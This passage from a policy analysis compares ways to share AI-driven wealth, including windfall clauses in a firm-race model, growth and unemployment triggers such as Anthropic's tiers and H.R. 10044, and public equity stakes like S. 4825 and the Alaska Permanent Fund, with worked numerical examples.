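Each firm in the model has a capability, which determines how fast it could build the technology if it ignored safety. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. The last ingredient is "enmity", which runs from 0, if a firm considers a rival's victory as good as its own, to 1, if it considers it as bad as a disaster. When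 firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses:

safety = lead over the second firm / enmity (with a maximum of 1)

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Any more caution would let its rival overtake it.

Now suppose both firms sign a clause under which the winner gives away 71 percent of its prize, and they consider a prize donated to good causes 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Losing matters less, because most of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. The second firm therefore has less reason to cut corners, so the leader can raise its safety to 1 and still win. On a scale where a certain victory with no donation is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 and the second firm's rises from 0.20 to 0.57. The leader keeps less of the prize, but it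 no longer has a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining. In a typical race between two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, both would gain even from pledging the entire prize, as long as they considered the donation no more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Firms will accept causes they like less when the race is more dangerous, for example because of more competitors or greater enmity. Firms are often even more willing to join once they know their positions, so Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw.

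That conclusion doesn't hold for a firm with a long lead. In the two-firm example, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5. If both firms pledged everything early and consider the donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 0.6. By the model's formulas, the leader would do better without a clause whenever its lead is more than 0.3, which happens in about 72 percent of races. In most of those races the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway, so its withdrawal wouldn't cause a disaster. But the public would lose the money when one firm was dominant, which is when sharing matters most.

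The model also assumes that the clause binds nobody until every competitor has signed, that courts can enforce it, and that a disaster hurts all firms equally. The large effect on safety in the model comes from very large pledges. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm with profits of 2 percent of gross world product would give away about 10 percent of them. A pledge of that size would raise the leader's safety in the first example only from 0.40 to 0.43, so the schedule might raise a lot of money but would hardly slow a race.

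### The predistribution objection

In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that a windfall clause starts too late. It takes effect only after one company has become extraordinarily rich. Like Bores, they worry that such a company could overturn the promise or ignore it. The clause also doesn't address what made the company so dominant.

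Huang and Manning prefer predistribution, which means spreading the opportunity to profit from AI before the wealth becomes concentrated. Their suggestions include giving more people a financial stake in AI companies, sharing computing power between countries, and favoring tools that help workers do more over tools that replace them.

They understate how much the clause would raise when they write that a company with profits of 10 percent of gross world product would give away about 1.81 percent of those profits. The schedule requires 1.81 percent of gross world product, which is 18 percent of the profits. At 2025 levels that is about $2.1 trillion a year, or roughly $260 for every person in the world. The company would still keep $9.7 trillion before tax, so the objection about power still holds.

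The best reply is that a clause doesn't prevent anyone from acting earlier. Huang and Manning accept that the two approaches can complement each other and that redistribution may be necessary. If predistribution fails, or governments don't seriously attempt it, a clause that costs almost nothing in the meantime would be useful. A contract that a firm signed while it was weak is also easier to enforce than a new tax on a firm that is already powerful.

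Huang and Manning think governments would probably step in before a company reached 1 percent, because the United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at about 0.4 percent of world output, and Britain nationalized the East India Company. But a government strong enough to break up a company should also be strong enough to make it honor a contract, so these examples support the clause more than Huang and Manning intend. The clause is most likely to fail if AI gives a company a kind of power that Bell did not have.

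Drafters can address part of the objection by moving the thresholds. If the 20 percent rate began at 0.1 percent of gross world product, Nvidia would owe about $29 billion a year instead of $1.4 billion. Few firms would volunteer for that, so a lower threshold would probably have to be set by law, which would make the clause a tax.

### Triggers based on growth

A growth trigger would start payments when a whole economy, rather than one firm, grew unusually fast. It would cover the possibility that AI might enrich an economy without making any single firm enormously profitable. Governments have already used growth triggers in debt contracts. Securities that Ukraine issued in 2015, for example, paid investors only for years in which real GDP grew by more than 3 percent, with the payment due two years later.

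An AI policy with a growth trigger might pay households half of any economic growth above 4 percent a year. If a $30 trillion economy grew by 6 percent, the extra two points would be worth $600 billion. Households would receive $300 billion of that, or about $880 per person in a population of 340 million.

A trigger based on a single year's growth can cause false alarms, because fast growth often follows a slump. IMF figures show that world output shrank by 3.0 percent in 2020 and grew by 6.5 percent in 2021, but that growth was a recovery from the pandemic and had little to do with new technology. Averaging over the two years lowers the rate to about 1.6 percent and prevents the false alarm, but it also means a longer delay before the trigger responds to a real acceleration.

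The other problem is that growth is a rate of change. Suppose AI makes an economy grow by 8 percent a year for five years, and growth then returns to 2 percent. Payments would stop, although the economy would still be much larger and people who had lost their jobs might still be out of work. A better rule would compare the size of the economy with its earlier trend, so that payments continued as long as the extra output did.

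Productivity, usually measured as output per hour of work, is closer than GDP to what AI is supposed to change. A country can raise its GDP by adding workers or building data centers, but it raises productivity only by getting more from each hour. If a firm needs 90 hours of labor to make goods that used to take 100, its productivity rises by 11 percent while its output stays the same. A GDP trigger would miss that change, but a productivity trigger could detect it if enough firms did the same. Productivity can also rise in a recession, however, when the least productive firms close.

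Neither figure shows who gains. Suppose an economy grows from $100 to $110 while workers' share of income falls from 60 to 54 percent. Wages fall from $60 to $59.40. If workers had kept their 60 percent share, wages would have risen to $66. A growth trigger would treat the two cases identically.

Gains can be just as uneven between countries. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the IMF raised its 2026 forecast for world growth to 3.1 percent but warned that the AI boom and high energy costs were widening economic divides. A trigger based on world growth could fire because of a boom in a few rich countries, and one based on national growth would not help a country whose export industries AI had undercut. Growth is therefore a better guide to how much a government can afford to pay than to who should receive the money.

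## Unemployment and wage triggers

Job and wage data are a closer measure of who needs help than profits or growth. Five American proposals from 2026 would use these data to start or expand a policy. In April, OpenAI suggested in a policy paper that safety nets should expand when job displacement passes a preset level. Anthropic's economic policy framework, published in June, sorts its recommendations by the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). The other three are Senator Schatz's planned bill, the "AI Dividend" from Bores's congressional campaign, and the House bill to tax AI companies (H.R. 10044).

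| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, or above historical peaks, with no set duration | Training and savings accounts, then longer unemployment benefits, then lasting income support |
| OpenAI's paper | Displacement above preset levels, which the paper leaves undefined | Larger safety nets |
| Schatz's planned bill | Unemployment above 5.5 percent for two quarters | A government-wide response |
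| Bores's AI Dividend | Falling labor force participation, falling wages in affected sectors, and productivity growth without job growth | Payments to the public |
| H.R. 10044 | A broad unemployment rate, U-4, above 5.0 percent | A rising tax on AI companies, which pays for public jobs |

OpenAI's paper describes a kind of trigger but doesn't set the levels that would activate it. Someone would still have to choose them, perhaps in the middle of the crisis. They would also have to decide how to measure displacement, which isn't a standard published statistic.

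Schatz proposes specific numbers, although his bill was only a plan when Axios reported on it. In the 2001 recession, his rule would have taken effect in July 2002, eight months after the recession ended, because unemployment didn't rise above 5.5 percent until December 2001. The aid would still have helped somewhat, because unemployment kept rising until mid-2003.

If Congress does not pass H.R. 10044 before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

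### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as its main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. In the 5 percent tier, the headline figures look normal while AI steadily reduces the value of people's skills. The measures for this tier include training grants tied to particular employers, easier occupational licensing, and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them. Anthropic thinks these steps make sense now in almost any scenario, so the first real trigger is 10 percent unemployment.

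If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic proposes longer unemployment benefits, extra help for workers in the hardest-hit industries, and monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job. American unemployment has reached 10 percent in only three periods since monthly records began in 1948: ten months in 1982 and 1983, one month in 2009, and four months in 2020. A strict 10 percent trigger would have been met in only one month of the Great Recession, almost two years after the recession began. Anthropic's wording, "about" 10 percent, allows an earlier start but requires someone to decide which rates are close enough.

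The top tier is vaguer because "historical peaks" could mean unemployment of 10.8 percent (1982), 14.8 percent (April 2020) or roughly 25 percent (1933), and a rule would need to specify which. Anthropic describes unemployment at levels "never before sustained", which probably rules out the brief peak of 2020. If the Depression doesn't count either, the top tier begins at 10.8 percent, less than a point above the middle one.

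A duration condition would also help distinguish a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human work, a distinction Anthropic considers important. Either could cause ten percent unemployment, but a temporary shock calls for support that ends when the labor market recovers, while a lasting fall in demand calls for permanent programs. Some measures that help in the first case could do harm in the second. Tax credits for keeping workers on, for example, tie people's income more tightly to jobs that may never be viable again. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its lower-tier measures if conditions approach the top tier, so a rise in unemployment would sometimes trigger the end of an existing policy.

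The most questionable use of the 10 percent level is as a trigger for slowing AI. Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement once disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, at the level of the middle tier. Any unemployment trigger is late for rules meant to slow displacement, and 10 percent would be later than most. Anthropic's reason for waiting is that economies normally absorb disruption. It also wants the rules to cover every firm, since a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the rest. That is a good reason for having a law, but it doesn't bear on when the law should take effect. An AI developer also has a commercial interest in such rules taking effect late.

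### The sliding tax in H.R. 10044

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six measures of unemployment. The official one, U-3, counts people who have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. U-4 adds discouraged workers, who want a job and have looked in the past year but have stopped because they believe there is nothing for them:

U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) / (labor force + discouraged workers)

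U-4 is usually 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points above the official unemployment rate, so a U-4 threshold of 5.0 percent corresponds to an official rate of about 4.7 or 4.8 percent.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. While U-4 is 5.0 percent or less, they would pay the starting rate of either 2 percent of the market value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever amount is larger. Revenue would include certain dealings with related companies. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million at the revenue rate. It would owe more at the token rate only if its tokens had a market value of more than $15 billion, which could happen if it gave away much of its service and the free tokens counted.

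In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar says the bill uses revenue as a second measure because AI companies could escape a tax on tokens alone by changing what they call a token. He prefers both measures to a tax on profits, which may have nothing to do with AI.

When U-4 rises above 5.0 percent, formulas in the bill raise both percentages. A small survey error therefore changes the tax less than it could under a single cut-off. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI companies have $100 billion in taxable revenue, and the 3 percent rate goes up by one point for each point of U-4 above 5. The tax raises $4 billion when U-4 is 6 percent and $6 billion when it is 8 percent. If a survey error puts U-4 at 6.5 percent when it is really 6.4, the companies pay an extra $100 million. If the rate instead stayed at 3 percent until U-4 reached 6.5 and then doubled, the same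 error would cost them $3 billion.

A sliding schedule also gives politicians less reason to fight over a tenth of a point, and it needs no separate rule for ending the response, because the rate falls as unemployment does. But it applies only to responses that a government can adjust in small steps, such as taxes or weeks of benefits, and not to opening a new agency.

The larger problem with the bill is how little money it could raise. At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $107 billion in yearly revenue, and 3 percent of that is $3.2 billion. If a public job costs $80,000 a year with benefits, that would fund 40,000 jobs. Other companies would pay too, but even five times the revenue would fund only about 200,000 jobs, far fewer than the 1.7 million people that one point of unemployment represents in a labor force of 170 million.

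Casar answers that AI use would grow along with unemployment, and so would revenue from the tax. That revenue could still fall far short of replacing the lost jobs. Suppose AI replaces 1.7 million workers who cost their employers $80,000 each, or $136 billion in all, and the employers pay AI companies a fifth of that, about $27 billion. A 3 percent tax on the new revenue would raise $0.8 billion, enough for about 10,000 jobs. Replacing every lost job would take a 500 percent tax. The program could still do some good, since most displaced workers would presumably find other work and AI companies have plenty of revenue that doesn't come from replacing workers. But Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, have reason to warn that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope".

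The money might also arrive slowly. The tax is annual, its charge on covered transactions would take effect a year after enactment, and a new Work Protection Administration would have to run grant competitions before anyone was hired. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and very high unemployment might be declared one. The companies would gain the most from a suspension when the rate was highest.

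### A month-by-month example

Suppose unemployment has been 4.5 percent for at least a year and then rises by 0.3 points a month, starting in January. That is close to the pace of the Great Recession, when unemployment rose from 5.0 to 10.0 percent in the 18 months to October 2009. The example assumes that all the rules are already law, that the Bureau publishes each month's figures in the following month, and that U-4 stays 0.2 points above the official rate. It also assumes that Schatz's two quarters means six months in a row above 5.5 percent, and that Anthropic's middle tier requires a single month at 10 percent or more.

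| Trigger | Figures that meet the condition | Unemployment that month | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044's rates begin to rise | February | 5.1% | March |
| The 0.5-point rule | March | 5.4% | April |
| Schatz's rule | September | 7.2% | October |
| Anthropic's 10 percent tier | July of the second year | 10.2% | August of the second year |

The 0.5-point rule, from the 2025 U.S. Senate bill on unemployment insurance, compares the three-month average unemployment rate with its recent low. The average rises from 4.8 percent in February to 5.1 percent in March, against a low of 4.5 percent, so the rule is met in March. Schatz's condition is first met in April, at 5.7 percent, and must hold through September. Anthropic's tier is reached sixteen months after the 0.5-point rule is met, by which time another 8 million people have become unemployed.

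The starting unemployment rate affects when the fixed-level triggers fire, but not the moving one. From 4.0 percent, the 0.5-point rule would still fire on March's figures, while Schatz's rule would fire on November's and Anthropic's tier on August's in the second year. The timing of Schatz's rule also depends on its wording. If the rise from 4.5 percent began in February instead of January, the rule would be met in September if it required two quarterly averages above 5.5 percent, in October if it required six straight months above that level, and in December if it required two calendar quarters with every month above it.

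The threshold for Anthropic's top tier is so vague that it could cover very different levels of unemployment. If unemployment kept rising at the same pace, it would pass its 1982 peak in October of the second year, its 2020 peak in November of the third, and its 1933 peak in September of the sixth.

The triggers fire in a different order when unemployment rises slowly. At 0.4 points a year, the 0.5-point rule never fires, Schatz's rule fires after about three years, and Anthropic's 10 percent tier fires after almost fourteen. A legislature that doesn't know how fast AI will displace people therefore has a good reason to use both a moving trigger and a fixed one, as the Senate bill does.

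Wyden's draft successor to that bill also lengthens benefits in steps. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026) describes this as doubling the benefits, which implies 52 weeks in total, whereas the 2025 bill would have added up to 52 weeks to the regular 26. If the draft uses the same three-month average as that bill, the 8.5 percent step would take effect with the March figures of the second year, four months before Anthropic's middle tier.

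### Why Extended Benefits fires late and unevenly

Anthropic notes that the triggers of Extended Benefits, the existing program from 1970, can fire late and unevenly.

Extended benefits start late partly because of the indicator that triggers them. Every state must pay them when its insured unemployment rate is at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. The insured rate is far below the ordinary unemployment rate. In the Great Recession, it peaked at about 5 percent nationally, when more than 9 percent of the labor force was unemployed.

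States may also adopt a test based on total unemployment. It adds 13 weeks of benefits when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 6.5 percent and at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. In the month-by-month example, a state whose unemployment rate matched the national average would meet this test on August's figures, five months after the 0.5-point rule was met.

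Because the better test is optional, workers in states with the same unemployment rate can get different benefits. Suppose two neighboring states both have unemployment of 7 percent, up from 5, and insured unemployment of 3 percent, but only one has adopted the test. A laid-off factory worker in that state gets 13 more weeks of benefits, while one in the other state gets no extra weeks. States normally pay half the cost of extended benefits, so those with weak finances have a reason not to adopt the test. In past recessions, Congress has dealt with this by temporarily covering the full cost.

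Anthropic suggests extending unemployment benefits automatically and uniformly across states. It lists this among its measures for 10 percent unemployment, although a government would have to reform the trigger well before unemployment reached that level for the change to help. An earlier trigger alone would not get money to people sooner, because many states still use the computer systems on which the pandemic's emergency extensions took months to set up.

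### Evidence on longer benefits

The usual objection to extending unemployment benefits is that people look less hard for work while receiving them. This effect is hard to measure because benefits last longest where jobs are scarcest, so a simple comparison will make long benefits look like a cause of unemployment.

Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis used errors in unemployment data to estimate how extending benefits affects unemployment. In the Great Recession, states extended benefits according to early unemployment estimates that statisticians later revised, so some states paid for extra weeks that the corrected figures would not have triggered. These states did little worse than others whose true unemployment was similar. The results imply that lengthening benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

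Anthropic cites this study, along with research on the pandemic, to support its conclusion that extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Anthropic doesn't mention the work of Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues, who compared neighboring counties across state borders and found a much larger effect on unemployment. The false-alarm study is more convincing because its comparison relies on errors in the data rather than differences between states, but not all economists have accepted it.

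There is less dispute that households cut their spending sharply when benefits stop, and that other programs make up only part of the loss.

All of this evidence comes from slumps that ended. When jobs come back, waiting for one in the same trade may be sensible. If AI has permanently reduced demand for that trade, longer benefits could pay people to wait for jobs that won't return, and nobody has tested how large that effect would be. Anthropic suggests that as extensions lengthen, payments should move toward a common floor instead of following past wages. An engineer who receives $900 a week and a cashier who receives $350 might both end up at $500. That would be harder on the engineer, but it is difficult to justify paying one person more than another for years because of jobs they no longer have.

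### People who stop looking for work

The official unemployment rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work, so job losses can leave it almost unchanged. In a town of 1,000 adults where 592 have jobs and 28 are looking for one, the rate is 4.5%. If AI puts 20 people out of work and they all give up looking, the rate rises only to 4.7%.

| What the 20 people do | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with jobs |
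|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | 4.5% | 59.2% |
| All 20 look for work | 7.7% | 57.2% |
| 10 look and 10 stop | 6.2% | 57.2% |
| All 20 stop | 4.7% | 57.2% |

The town has lost the same number of jobs in each case, but only the first two would meet Schatz's 5.5 percent level. U-4, the measure in the House bill, also counts discouraged workers. If five of the 20 who stopped are discouraged workers, U-4 is 5.5 percent in the last case. It still excludes those who retired early, went back to school or stayed home to care for a relative, even if they would have preferred to keep working.

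Unemployment figures can also easily overlook young people. Anthropic reports that employment growth has been weaker in recent years for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A graduate who can't find a first job and starts another degree may never appear as unemployed. A count of displaced workers would also miss this loss, because the graduate was never laid off.

Bores addresses this gap by using labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. But participation also falls when a population ages. In the United States it has dropped from 67.3 percent in early 2000 to roughly 62 percent, largely because of retirement. A trigger based on the overall figure would eventually fire even if AI had no effect on employment. Limiting it to people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of the false alarms but also exclude the workers in their late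 fifties who are most likely to retire when they lose a job.

Productivity growth without job growth, another of Bores's indicators, has a similar flaw. If retirement or low immigration keeps the workforce from growing, an economy can have full employment and rising productivity without adding jobs. The indicator is more informative when the number of people who want work is growing.

### People who keep their jobs at lower pay

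Experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) suggest that AI may change what people do at work more than whether they work. Some workers will earn less as a result. A translator who used to charge for a full translation may now get half as much for correcting a machine's draft. Official figures count as employed anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, so the translator would still count as employed even if almost all the work disappeared.

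An unemployment trigger cannot detect a fall in wages among people who keep their jobs. Anthropic recommends that governments also watch underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them. The House bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 through 2031 to study how AI affects work. The Bureau's reports would have to cover lower pay, shorter hours and temporary jobs. The tax rate would still depend only on U-4, so the Bureau could report a collapse in wages without any change in the tax.

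Drafters could use wages directly, but average wages sometimes rise when workers are doing badly. If a firm with five workers earning $20 an hour and five earning $40 dismisses three of the lower-paid workers, its average wage rises from $30 to about $34, although nobody has had a raise. The same thing happened nationally in April 2020, when average hourly pay jumped because so many low-paid workers had lost their jobs. A trigger based on a fall in average pay would have missed that month, one of the worst for workers on record.

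A survey can prevent this error by following the same people over time and comparing each worker's pay with what that worker earned a year earlier. Dismissing low-paid workers then no longer raises the figure. The comparison still leaves out people with no pay to report, so it works best alongside a measure of employment.

Bores would look at wages in affected sectors, which should show a local fall sooner than a national average would. But someone has to decide which sectors are affected, and workers move between sectors. If a paralegal loses a $35-an-hour job and takes one in a shop at $18, the loss doesn't appear in average legal wages, which may even rise if the paralegal was among the lower-paid legal workers. The paralegal's own pay record is the best evidence of the loss, and wage insurance would pay on that basis without waiting for sector figures to change.

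### Whether AI has to be the cause

None of the unemployment figures in these proposals shows why people lost their jobs. A rule could require proof that AI caused the losses. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A5429A* (2025) would put a surcharge on certain corporations that use AI or data mining, or that have more than fifteen employees displaced by AI. H.R. 10044 includes a smaller test of the same kind. According to Rep. Casar's office, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

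Tests that attribute job losses to AI are hard to apply. Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to draft letters, and a year later it doesn't replace two typists who retire. It may have planned to save their salaries, or it may have found that it could manage without them. AI can also cause job losses at workplaces that don't use it. If an accounting firm loses its clients to a competitor that uses AI, the people it lays off have lost their jobs because of AI, but nothing in the firm's records would prove it.

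Employers also have reasons to misstate whether AI caused a layoff. A surcharge on AI layoffs would encourage them to blame something else, while a company that wants to impress investors may prefer to blame AI. Several bills would collect better evidence. Osmonbekov describes one that would require large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, and a bipartisan one that would track layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Attribution may still be unreliable, and GovAI warns that Congress could misallocate resources if it overreacts and leave workers unsupported if it prepares too little.

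The case for ignoring the cause of a job loss is strongest for income support. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors reducing the harm to workers of losing a job "for any reason". A laid-off worker has the same rent to pay whether the employer bought an AI system or lost a contract. Proving the cause also takes time. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, required the Labor Department to investigate each group's petition before anyone in it could qualify. A similar inquiry for AI would add to the detection delay, and workers who could not prove that AI caused their layoff would get nothing.

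The cause of unemployment matters more for other responses. Unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 after a banking crisis that had nothing to do with modern AI. Longer unemployment benefits were the right response then, but limits on automation would not have addressed the cause. If AI has permanently reduced the demand for labor, the government may need lasting programs that would be wasteful after an ordinary slump.

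To help decide whether to slow automation or make a temporary program permanent, a government could compare employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work with employment in similar occupations where it can't. This wouldn't require officials to explain each layoff. If jobs for customer service agents and junior programmers fall while jobs for nurses and electricians hold steady, AI is a plausible cause. If all four fall together, a recession is a more likely cause. The comparison would be too crude to decide whether one person deserves a payment.

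Wyden's draft combines the two approaches. It would extend benefits in a downturn for eligible workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, and the Senate Finance Committee describes a separate jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, such as gig workers. Only the Transition Wages, which Blake reports could provide up to 26 additional weeks of support during retraining, depend on displacement by technology. A worker who could not prove that technology caused the job loss would miss the extra help but keep the basic benefit, so a mistaken decision would do much less harm than if all support depended on proof.

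## AI dividends and public stakes: when they would pay out

An unemployment trigger determines when people get help, but the government still has to fund that help. Several proposals would raise the money from a public stake, in which a government or public fund holds shares in AI companies or rights to buy them. The returns would fund an AI dividend, a regular payment to the public.

A public stake has three dates that can be decades apart: the claim date, when the public acquires its shares or rights; the value date, when they become worth much more; and the payment date, when people receive money. For example, a baby born in 2026 with a Trump Account, the federal government's new investment account for children, owns the investments immediately but can't withdraw anything until 2044.

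### Four proposals and their dates

The largest plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would take half the shares of every company with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue and put them in a fund that could pay out 5 percent of its value each year.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April. The fund could invest in AI labs and in companies that adopt their technology, and distribute the returns directly to citizens (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

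Bores's AI Dividend would draw partly on what Axios describes as equity participation in frontier AI firms. The government would hold warrants, which would give it shares if the firms' valuations jumped. Anthropic prefers capital accounts, which belong to individuals.

| Proposal | Claim date | Value date | Payment date |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | 90 days after the bill becomes law, or after a company later qualifies | Immediately, at market prices | When Congress appropriates the money |
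| Public Wealth Fund | When companies donate shares or the fund buys them | As its investments rise | When the fund distributes returns |
| Bores's AI Dividend | When companies issue the warrants | When valuations jump | When his labor-market triggers fire |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | When the government seeds each account | Gradually, as the investments grow | When the owner withdraws money |

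The dates for the Public Wealth Fund are the least settled. Сизов describes the talks about OpenAI's 5 percent as preliminary and says any formal step would probably need approval from Congress. In June, Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported putting AI shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting them in Trump Accounts. A fund could pay every household within a year or two, but children with Trump Accounts would have to wait until they were 18.

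### How S. 4825 would acquire shares

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half the shares in each class. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. Its existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that stock is far more valuable than a tax on profits. He is probably right about AI developers, because their stock may be worth a great deal years before a profit tax or a windfall clause would collect anything.

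The $200 million revenue threshold is a low economic trigger, so the public would get its stake while a company was still fairly small. The revenue can come from data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company with other businesses would have only 90 days to split them off, and the shares would fall due at that deadline even if the split was unfinished. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* casts doubt on whether a large, integrated technology company could distinguish its AI business from the rest.

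The payment date is much less definite. Sanders's office promotes a 5 percent annual dividend, but the bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate that amount, less the fund's costs. Congress would still have to pass a spending law and decide how much to pay people directly and how much to spend on things like health care and housing. The authorized amount depends on the fund's average month-end value during the same fiscal year, so nobody would know the exact figure until September 30.

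The bill had no official cosponsors as of June, Fortune reported, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If the next Congress enacted the same text on March 1, 2027, the fund would receive its first shares around the end of May. If legislators then waited for the final figure, the first payments would probably come in 2028.

### What a 5 percent dividend amounts to

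For every $1 trillion that the companies are worth, the fund would hold $500 billion in shares. A 5 percent draw on that is $25 billion a year, or about $74 for each of 340 million people:

dividend per person = company value × 50% × 5% / 340 million

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, which implies companies worth $14 trillion in total.

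| Combined value of the companies | Yearly draw | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $25 billion | $74 |
| $14 trillion (the June estimate) | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| $50 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3,676 |
| $163 trillion | $4.08 trillion | $12,000 |

In the last row, everyone would receive $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. That is below the poverty line for someone living alone, though a family of four could get by on its $4,000 a month. For payments that large, the companies would have to be worth almost twelve times the June estimate. If their value grew by 20 percent a year, that would take between 13 and 14 years, and by then inflation would have reduced what $12,000 could buy.

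At the June valuations, the fund's $350 billion could give everyone a modest payment or give $24,000 a year to 14.6 million displaced workers, more than 8 percent of the American labor force. The bill leaves that choice to Congress.

The payments would also fall with the stock market. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if the companies' value halved, the dividend would fall to about $515, and anyone who had come to rely on the full amount would feel the loss.

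### Why shares gain value before they produce cash

Investors pay for profits they expect a company to earn later. Suppose they expect an AI company to earn nothing for five years and then $100 billion a year indefinitely. If they discount future profits at 10 percent a year, the company is worth about $621 billion today. Then suppose a new model performs so well that they expect twice the profits. The company's value doubles to $1.24 trillion, perhaps within a day, and a public fund with half the shares gains $310 billion five years before the company earns its first profits.

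The fund then has to turn that gain into cash, and there are three main ways to do it.

A company that trades at 25 times its yearly profits earns 4 percent of its market value each year, so its dividends couldn't cover a 5 percent draw even if it paid out all its profits. Private shareholders would also receive a dollar for every dollar the fund received, so a $350 billion draw would require $700 billion in dividends, more than two and a half times what Nvidia earns in a year at its latest pace.

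If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Axios interprets this as a ban on selling, but the wording may let the fund's managers sell if they choose. As Axios notes, the bill doesn't specify where else the cash would come from.

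The Treasury could borrow $350 billion a year to pay people now and repay the debt when the shares produced income. But it could also borrow to pay people without owning any shares. Owning shares would make the debt easier to repay if AI companies prospered, but the debt would remain if they failed.

As half-owner, the government could also press companies to pay larger dividends. The bill would create a seven-member commission to vote the public's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most decisions but would need support from some private shareholders to pass its own proposals. It would also have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment as well as financial solvency, which would give it reasons not to maximize income. For example, persuading companies to automate more slowly might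 protect jobs but reduce the dividend.

### The Alaska model

Most proposals for an AI dividend cite the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created by constitutional amendment in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's mineral revenue goes into it, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Celebrating 50 Years* (2026). Alaskans received their first dividend in 1982, six years after the fund was created.

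The state may now draw up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. Universal Asset Owners' *Sovereign Wealth Funds* gives the exact rule, which averages the first five of the preceding six fiscal years. This protects the budget from a bad year in the markets, but it also delays the benefit of a good one. Suppose a fund has been worth $100 billion for years, jumps to $400 billion in year 1 and stays there:

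| Year | Average value under Alaska's rule | Maximum draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 | $160 billion | $8 billion |
| 4 | $220 billion | $11 billion |
| 5 | $280 billion | $14 billion |
| 6 | $340 billion | $17 billion |
| 7 | $400 billion | $20 billion |

The draw doesn't rise until year 3 and takes until year 7 to catch up. S. 4825 averages over only the months of the current fiscal year, so its payments would respond much sooner to a boom or a crash.

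Alaska's fund has had trouble with cash too. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, so the state can spend only the realized earnings, which are held in a separate account. In *Understanding the Fund*, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation warns that this account may not have enough to meet its obligations, however much the whole fund is worth. The trustees want a constitutional amendment to merge the account with the principal. An AI fund would probably have a worse shortage, because many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends and the fund would have a narrower range of investments to sell than Alaska does.

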